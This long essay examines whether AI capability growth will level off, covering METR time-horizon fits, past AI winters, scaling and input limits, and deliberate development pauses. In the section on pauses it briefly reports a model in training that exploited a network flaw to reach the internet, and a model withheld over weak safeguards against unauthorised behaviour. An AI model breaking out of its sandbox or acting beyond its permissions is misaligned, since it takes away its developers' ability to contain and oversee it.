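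Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the influence over the fitted curve. If a curve predicts five minutes for a model whose real horizon is 30 seconds, the prediction is ten times too high, but the error is only 4.5 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, a prediction 10% too high is off by 17 minutes. Once the errors are squared, the second counts about 15 times as heavily as the first. If they were measured on a logarithmic scale before squaring, the first would count nearly 600 times as heavily as the second.

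The single logistic curve therefore depends mostly on the last few models, whose horizons happened to rise by fairly similar numbers of minutes. A steady rise in minutes looks like the middle of an S-curve. Fitting the logarithm of the horizon seems better than fitting minutes, because the uncertainty in METR's estimates grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. METR also fitted a logistic curve in its original paper, and that curve's inflection point was far in the future.

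### What happens when S-curves multiply?

Ge and colleagues support their forecast with a theorem about a simplified case, in which overall ability is the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each curve grows at a nearly constant rate until around its inflection point, and then almost stops. With four curves, overall growth therefore starts at about four times the rate of a single curve and falls by about one curve's rate around each inflection point, until it almost stops.

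Under the theorem, the product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, and its growth rate declines between the first and the last. After the last inflection point, the product stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum.

The theorem can't show that a plateau is near, because the plateau follows from fixing the number of parts in advance. If researchers keep adding new parts, growth can continue, much as it can when one technology replaces another. Ge and colleagues accept this and say the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive, a question they leave to others.

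### How did the forecast turn out?

The single logistic curve proved wrong almost immediately. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, using the original tasks. That was above the ceiling the curve implied, but the confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this estimate alone could not show that the ceiling was too low. GPT-5.2 then reached about six hours and Opus 4.6 about 12 hours.

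These later estimates use the enlarged set of tasks, which raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The same percentage increase would put the implied ceiling at five or six hours, still about half the estimate for Opus 4.6.

The two-part model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, so it needs to be tested on later data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, was published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports continued gains on the company's internal research tasks,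 with success on two-to-four-hour tasks rising from 23% in March to 46% in October.

All this counts against a plateau in mid-2026, but a few months are too short to rule out a gradual slowdown. The old exponential trend was also too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, calculates that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 had reached more than half of that by February.

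Ge and colleagues were right that such forecasts are fragile, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their data could support a ceiling of a few hours or no ceiling, depending on how they measured the errors.

### Could METR detect a plateau now?

A plateau would now be harder to detect than in 2025, because few tasks are hard enough for the best models. METR's enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others would take. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so METR could not have used that set to detect time horizons levelling off at 20 hours.

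ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise METR's time horizons by 28% to 47%. A bigger concern for the trend is that METR may have assigned more skilled people to harder tasks. This would make the human times for hard tasks too short relative to those for easy tasks, which could distort the doubling time. Nobody outside METR has the data to check.

Greenblatt expects time horizons to lose their clear meaning beyond about a month of work. A working month is roughly 14 times as long as Opus 4.6's horizon, a gap of just under four doublings. At one doubling every 89 days, the best models would reach a month in about 11 months, perhaps before any ceiling became visible.

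### What else could give warning?

Knowing the limit, even roughly, is the most useful for predicting when growth will level off, because a large error in the limit can cause only a small error in the date. Hubbert's higher estimate assumed a third more oil than his lower one but delayed the predicted peak by only five years. With exponential growth, the date depends on the logarithm of the limit, so if a technology's performance doubles every seven months, a limit ten times higher delays the inflection point by only 23 months.

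Nobody has identified a limit for time horizons. Growth might even speed up as they get longer, because a model that can do projects lasting several months may already have the skills for ones lasting several years. Greenblatt expects this effect to become important eventually.

Input growth can also reveal a coming slowdown while output still looks exponential. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Companies at first used only a small share of their computing power for this, so they could increase that share very quickly.

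Suppose total computing power triples every year, and reinforcement learning's share of it also triples, starting from 1%. Computing power for reinforcement learning then grows ninefold a year. After four years the share is 81% and can't triple again, so growth drops to little more than threefold. *METR Time Horizons* uses this reasoning to predict a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. The argument could fail if companies find another method to scale up, but it gives a reason to expect a slowdown at a particular time, which the curve alone can't do.

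A forecaster who doesn't know a trend's limits or inputs can still ask how long trends usually last. Under a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993, a trend observed at a random point in its life has a 1/(1 + *r*) chance of lasting at least another *r* times its present age. METR's trend begins with GPT-2 and is almost eight years old. A forecaster can also start from AI Impacts' collection, in which periods of progress lasted 20 years on average. The last column assumes that such a period is equally likely to end in any year.

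| Trend lasts at least another | Gott's rule | Average of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 89% | 95% |
| 2 years | 80% | 90% |
| 4 years | 67% | 82% |
| 8 years | 50% | 67% |

Both methods suggest that a trend like this will probably continue for the next year or two, though there is a real chance it won't. The figures for eight years are much less believable. This trend is hardly a random example, since people noticed it because it was unusually steep, and AI Impacts collected mostly physical technologies that improved far more slowly. If the trend doubled every seven months for eight more years, starting from Opus 4.6, AI could do tasks that take a person about 80 years of full-time work.

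## Has AI progress levelled off before, and is it doing so now?

AI has had two long slumps, which researchers call AI winters, beginning in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. Both followed extravagant promises, and funding fell sharply in both, but it is less clear that AI stopped improving.

### The first winter

In 1954 a program from Georgetown University and IBM translated about 60 Russian sentences into English, and its makers hoped to solve machine translation within five years. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

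Most programs of the time solved problems by searching through sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each step, planning ten steps ahead means considering ten billion sequences. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that neural networks with a single layer of adjustable connections can't solve some very easy problems, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers could, but nobody had a practical way to train them.

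Machine translation was the first area of AI to lose its funding. A US government committee concluded in 1966 that machines translated more slowly and less accurately than people, at twice the cost. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's research council that AI had not overcome the explosive growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as problems get larger, and most British universities lost support for AI research. DARPA, the US military's research agency, came under pressure to fund work with direct military uses. In 1976 it declined to extend a five-year speech recognition programme, even though one of the resulting systems could recognise sentences drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

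Other research continued on smaller budgets. Stanford's MYCIN recommended antibiotics using several hundred hand-written rules, and in one small test specialists rated its advice at least as highly as that of Stanford's doctors. In 1977, a Canadian program began translating weather bulletins, which have a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences.

### The second winter

Programs like MYCIN, known as expert systems, started the next boom. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to choose the parts for customers' orders, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and converse, and DARPA planned to spend about a billion dollars over a decade on machine intelligence.

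The limit this time was that people had to write each rule, and the systems failed on cases nobody had foreseen. XCON grew to thousands of rules, about half of which changed every year as DEC's products changed. Companies had also bought expensive computers designed for the programming language Lisp, and that market collapsed in 1987 when ordinary workstations became fast enough to do the same work. DARPA cut its AI spending in the late 1980s. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 after spending around $400 million without reaching its main goals.

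Much of today's AI builds on work done around that time. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. By 1989 a network at Bell Labs could read handwritten postcodes. IBM researchers were replacing hand-written rules for speech and translation with statistics learned from data.

### Did ability level off, or only money?

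Expert systems come closest to a real plateau in ability, because adding rules brought smaller and smaller gains. Minsky and Papert proved that single-layer networks had a limit. But in both cases a particular method levelled off, much as the filament bulb did.

Chess is the best-measured ability across the second winter. The ratings Felten plotted rose in a nearly straight line from the 1980s onwards, and a program first beat a grandmaster in a tournament game in 1988. Chess may be unrepresentative because faster computers improve chess programs so directly. Nobody had a general measure of AI for either period, so ability across the whole field may still have slowed. Funding clearly fell much further than the best-measured abilities did.

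### Claims of a wall since 2024

In November 2024 journalists reported that larger models were bringing disappointing gains. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* summarises the claims that OpenAI's Orion had improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, that Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. The research firm SemiAnalysis replied that Opus had performed well, but that Anthropic was using it to produce training data for a smaller model, which was much cheaper to run.

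OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, to a lukewarm reception. Later data help explain why. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared pretraining loss with capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
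|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the others and scored ten points above GPT-4o. But o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, mostly through reinforcement learning. The reports were right that pretraining had become a less attractive way to spend money, but this didn't indicate a plateau in overall ability.

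Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, was more careful. He said in a December 2024 talk that pretraining "as we know it" would end because companies had run out of internet text. A guest in Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models* points out that listeners often dropped the qualification. A year later, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research was beginning. He expected existing methods to keep improving for a while but to fall short of human-like learning. Pretraining then improved a great deal in 2026, which counts against an end to pretraining. But OpenAI credits long-term research as well as computing power for the improvement, which fits Sutskever's view that progress would need new ideas.

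Claims that AI progress had stalled were loudest after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", but many users had expected much more, and some asked for the previous model back. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much as the one before, and continuing that pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ calculations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run would need at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips. GPT-5 was therefore a poor test of whether scaling still worked.

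GPT-5 was also roughly on METR's trend for time horizons, and the next models arrived within months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as an inflection point after which AI could solve many harder coding problems.

*On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argued that a model's size had become a poor guide to its performance. One example was an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed a 176-billion-parameter model from two years earlier. Hooker expected better data, better algorithms and more computing while a model is in use to matter more than larger training runs. Anthropic's record fits this fairly well. According to IT之家, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, under a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed to stay on the earlier trend.

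Hooker also sat on the panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which reported on 10 November 2026. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel found that good new data for scaling was running short and that frontier models cost too much to train. The panel expected smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to drive the next phase. It also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Within two weeks, OpenAI had published evidence of its fastest pretraining gains in years.

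### How METR found a sevenfold speed-up

OpenAI measures loss as log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 represents the same uncertainty about the next piece of text as a choice between 2.7 equally likely options. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of 0.76, equivalent to 2.1 options, and expects further new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

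METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the loss of 13 models by release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Before February 2026, loss fell by 0.022 per year. Afterwards it fell by 0.156 per year, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of the loss that remains above the floor.

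The flat period before the break accounts for much of the ratio's size. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released at most a year apart, and then hardly moved until the end of 2025. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, it fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year. The pace in 2026 was nearly four times that average, but perhaps no faster than just before GPT-4.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. This would explain the acceleration without any change in the underlying pace of research. It also fits OpenAI's account, which attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment and less to automation. If gw is right, the loss may fall more slowly once OpenAI has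 caught up.

Some of the flat period may also come from OpenAI changing its tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so loss per piece can rise even if a model is no worse. Mowshowitz mentions this possibility and Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. The sample of code is also small. However, Microsoft's MAI-2 scored 0.819 on the same sample with the same tokenizer. Microsoft presumably did not train it on OpenAI's code, so overlap with the training data is unlikely to explain why losses in 2026 were so low.

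### Did progress speed up once or several times?

The loss record leaves out most of the progress from reinforcement learning, so broader indices are a better guide to overall ability. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR study of Anthropic, which found that the company's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

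In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous critic argues that Anthropic had the same speed-up as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. On this reading, the industry as a whole has not doubled its pace twice. Epoch AI likewise found a one-off jump for reasoning models, which then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

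On this reading, growth could settle at the new, faster rate without accelerating again. OpenAI's figures show no slowdown so far. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts the rise in OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

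The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are stronger evidence of continued progress. In September, The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. In November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Claude later cut it to 76,000, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. AI could not have produced such results in 2024. But mathematics has unusually clear goals and proofs that a computer can check, so AI could progress rapidly there while levelling off in work where goals are less clear and results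 are harder to check.

### How long are the tasks that AI completes at work?

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks differ from real jobs because a computer can score every one, none involves working with other people or AI agents, and few have penalties for mistakes. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tested such objections against data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Extrapolating METR's trend with a capability index gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026 at an 80% success rate. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes). The gap had widened between June and October.

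OpenAI's report looks more favourable because it gives success rates for tasks that take several hours. Applying METR's curve to those rates shows how METR's and OpenAI's findings can both be right. The last two rows use assumed typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
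| Implied horizon at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a pace similar to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The agents became much better at long tasks but still failed at many short ones. The 80% figures are rough because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported, though they are close to Naam's 12 minutes.

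Agents' success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) notes. Such changes could make the improvement look larger or smaller than it is, since researchers may learn which tasks suit the agents or start giving them harder ones.

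Naam's critics replied that the capability index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied, and that some real tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal at an 80% threshold. If 15% of assignments can't be done, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its measured horizon may stay very short however capable it becomes. Naam's data show that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI reliably does unaided at these companies. They are weaker evidence of slow progress, because the result depends so much on the success rate required.

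### The record of forecasts

Simon's 1965 forecast was far too optimistic. Recent forecasts have missed in both directions. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated in its report that the pace of improvement was around twice the earlier rate, but considered 1.3 or 3 times quite possible.

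Other forecasters overestimated progress, at least on everyday work. The AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast by the AI Futures Project, implied time horizons at 80% success 111 times as long as those Naam calculated for real tasks at OpenAI, and 114 times as long as those for real tasks at Google. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so forecasters could underestimate progress on those while overestimating it on messier work.

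### Is anything levelling off now?

Pretraining loss, the broad capability indices and research mathematics all improved quickly in 2026, and none shows a plateau.

Reliability on ordinary work is the best candidate for a plateau, since the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose by only about a quarter in seven months. Whether research judgement is levelling off is also unclear, because nobody has a good measure of it. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, one of them credited the company's coding agent with key insights. These interviews suggest that judgement was still improving in late 2026, though they are too few to establish a trend.

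## Which inputs to AI could stop growing?

AI kept improving in 2026 partly because companies kept putting more into it. The main inputs are training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), data, researchers and better methods. Their recent growth rates differ widely:

- Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Companies rarely publish the figure, so analysts usually estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run, or from the size of the model and its training data.
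- OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) in 2020, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. That is growth of about 2.6-fold a year, though two models are a crude basis for a trend.
- Nobody has a good count of AI researchers. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, or about 18% a year. This is a rough proxy, because many company researchers publish little.
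- Better methods roughly halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a threefold saving each year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated this in 2024 by comparing over 200 test results from language models of different sizes and dates. The uncertainty is large, from five to 14 months.

### Why steady gains need multiplying inputs

A scaling law describes how pretraining loss falls as the inputs grow. In its simplest form,

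L = E + kC^(−0.15)

- *L* is the loss.
- *E* is the floor, which no amount of compute can remove.
- *C* is training compute.
- *k* is a constant.

The exponent follows from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, provided that developers enlarge the model and its training data together. Other studies give somewhat different values. Suppose that a model starts 0.25 above the floor:

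| Compute | Loss above the floor | Years needed at fivefold growth | Years needed if a company adds one unit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 2.9 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 4.3 | 999 |

Halving the remaining loss takes about 100 times as much compute. A company that added the same amount of compute each year would make good progress for a decade and then hardly any.

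Making the best use of extra compute also requires more text. In Hoffmann's results, data should grow roughly with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, the amount of text should grow about 2.2-fold.

### When would the money run out?

Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. The rest of the growth in compute comes from better chips, which deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year.

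xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is a starting point for estimating how long this could last. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. At a realistic working speed, that is about 400 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which would cost about $0.8 billion at $2 an hour. The table rounds this up to $1 billion for 2025 and applies the 3.5-fold growth rate.

The table also tracks total capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI describes as approaching $1 trillion a year. The combined computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year, but computing power is also getting cheaper, so spending on these chips grows about 1.7-fold a year. The table assumes that total capital spending on AI grows at the same rate as chip spending, and that world economic output is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows 5% a year.

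| Year | Largest training run | Share of world product | All AI capital spending | Share of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3.5 billion | 0.003% | $1 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2027 | $12 billion | 0.01% | $1.7 trillion | 1.3% |
| 2030 | $530 billion | 0.4% | $7.9 trillion | 5.4% |
| 2031 | $1.8 trillion | 1.2% | $13 trillion | 8.7% |
| 2032 | $6.4 trillion | 4% | $22 trillion | 14% |
| 2033 | $23 trillion | 13% | $37 trillion | 22% |

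On these assumptions, the largest training run passes 1% of world product in 2031 and 10% in 2033. Total spending passes 1% in 2027 and 10% in 2032. Halving the starting figure for the training run would delay its two dates by only about seven months.

Investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories, makes up about a quarter of world economic output. AI could hardly take most of that, so growth in AI spending has to slow by the early 2030s unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

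Investors could stop paying long before then. If chips and buildings lasted five years and investors wanted a 10% return, each $1 trillion invested would have to earn about $264 billion a year after running costs. Buildings last longer, so the required earnings are a little lower, but AI companies still need fast-growing revenue to justify even one more doubling of investment.

### Chips, memory and the length of training runs

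Growth in chip supply has already slowed. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Leading companies can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI notes that they still don't use most of the world's AI compute, but may capture much more of it within a few years. A company with 10% that doubled its share every year would have 80% after three years. After that, its compute could grow little faster than chip production.

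Training runs have also become longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects the leading models to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing replaced the lost growth, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. If it spent nine months on a single training run, it could do about 25 times as much computation as Grok 4 required. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach that size in mid-2027. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would be just enough for a training run that size by then. A year later, a run would need about 17 million, so companies would have to spread each run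 over several sites or build much larger ones.

Repeating the jumps between earlier GPT models would be even harder. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that making models a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he called unrealistic.

A shortage of memory could limit production of AI chips even if there were enough processors. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, because ordinary memory can't supply data as fast as the processor can use it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it, and a new factory takes years to build.

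### Electric power

The largest AI data centres now use nearly a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes. A site of that size takes about two years to build, but power stations and grid connections can take longer, so some companies generate electricity on site with gas turbines.

More efficient chips slow the growth in AI's demand for electricity but don't stop it. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and chips do 40% more work per unit of energy each year, electricity use grows about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, if AI used 1% of the world's electricity in 2026, it would pass 10% in about four years. Epoch AI expects the trends in computing and power to continue through 2030. That seems possible, but only if utilities and governments start approving and building much of the extra capacity soon.

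### Has AI run out of text?

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues forecast in 2022 that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised their forecast. They estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected the largest models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. If training sets keep growing 2.6-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, they will reach that size in mid-2027.

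Developers can also reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text. That would postpone the limit by about a year and a half.

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026, so a shortage of text had not stopped progress by then. One reason may be synthetic data, which is text generated by models to train other models. For example, a strong model can explain a difficult textbook in several ways or write practice problems with solutions. Models trained mainly on other models' output can gradually lose rare facts and unusual styles, but mixing in human text and filtering out mistakes reduce the problem.

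Reinforcement learning needs far less text, because the model learns from its own attempts. It does need a large supply of tasks whose results can be checked reliably. Developers can produce almost unlimited numbers of these tasks in mathematics and programming, but not for work such as managing people, where it may take years to tell whether a decision was good.

### A plateau by decision

Companies or governments could also choose to stop adding inputs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning in August 2026. A broader pause followed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a network flaw to reach the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI then resumed training without internet access, according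 to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI was not satisfied with its safeguards against unauthorised behaviour. The effect on progress was brief, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

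Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with over 100 more to follow.

The AI Futures Project's model suggests that delaying Anthropic's run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run can start with better methods.

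Waiting before using a new model for AI research would have a larger effect. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring 60 to 90. Lifland gives these median estimates, all very uncertain:

| Waiting period for every new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
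| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and that the company kept releasing products on schedule. But the article accepts that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

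None of these measures would cause a plateau. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. Competition makes any such pause difficult. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together.

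The economy might keep growing even during a successful pause in AI development. The AI Futures Project's plan would stop frontier development for a couple of years, but Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing models could still bring years of innovation as more people use them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could last longer than a pause and, if governments enforced them everywhere, would deliberately cap AI capabilities, although OpenAI expects them to change over time.

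### What nuclear power suggests

Nuclear power shows that restraint in separate countries can contribute to a worldwide plateau. The world's reactors produced under 100 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1970 and about 2,000 in 1990. Growth then slowed, and output in 2024 was almost the same as in 2006, just under 2,700. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a finished plant, Italy closed its reactors after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany closed its last three in 2023. High costs and cheap gas also held nuclear power back, so public opposition explains only part of the plateau.

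Countries that gave up nuclear power could get electricity from other sources, but a country that gave up advanced AI might have no close substitute and could fall behind its rivals. Restraint on AI would therefore be harder to sustain. But a gigawatt data centre is about as hard to hide as a reactor, which would help governments enforce an agreement restricting the largest training runs.

In 1974, biologists began a shorter pause, suspending some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms. Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. Within a decade, companies were selling human insulin made by modified bacteria. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* expresses doubt that AI companies will copy this example, because commercial rivals seldom hold back as scientific rivals sometimes do.

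### What if an input stops growing?

If training compute stopped growing, progress would slow but not necessarily stop. Suppose better methods keep making compute three times as effective each year, as they roughly did up to 2023. The table shows how long it would take to get the benefit of 100 times as much compute, which would halve the remaining loss in the scaling law above.

| Growth in training compute per year | Growth including better methods | Time to a hundredfold gain |
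|---|---|---|
| Fivefold, as now | 15-fold | 1.7 years |
| 3.6-fold, if runs stop getting longer | 11-fold | 1.9 years |
| 2.5-fold, in line with chip supply | 7.5-fold | 2.3 years |
| None | Threefold | 4.2 years |

If compute stopped growing, progress would continue at about 40% of its present pace. This estimate may be too optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new methods.

### Scenarios to 2030

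For the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, set out four scenarios, ranging from stalled progress to acceleration. The constraints on inputs suggest how each could come about:

| Progress by 2030 | What could produce it |
|---|---|
| Stalls | Investors withdraw or governments agree on a lasting limit, and new methods bring little |
| Slows | Compute grows only as fast as chip supply, and no new method matters as much as reinforcement learning did |
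| Continues | Spending keeps rising, and better methods make up for any shortage of chips, power or text |
| Accelerates | AI does much of the research, so methods improve faster than before |

A stall by 2030 looks the least likely of the four, because it would require more than one failure at once. Data centres take about two years to build. Even if investors funded no new ones, sites begun in 2026 would add computing power until about 2028, as long as their owners finished them. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also projects that capabilities will keep increasing, with systems working more independently and handling a wider range of professional tasks by the end of the decade.

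## Would AI that does AI research escape a plateau?

Research tends to slow when the number of researchers stops growing, but software can multiply much faster than people. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

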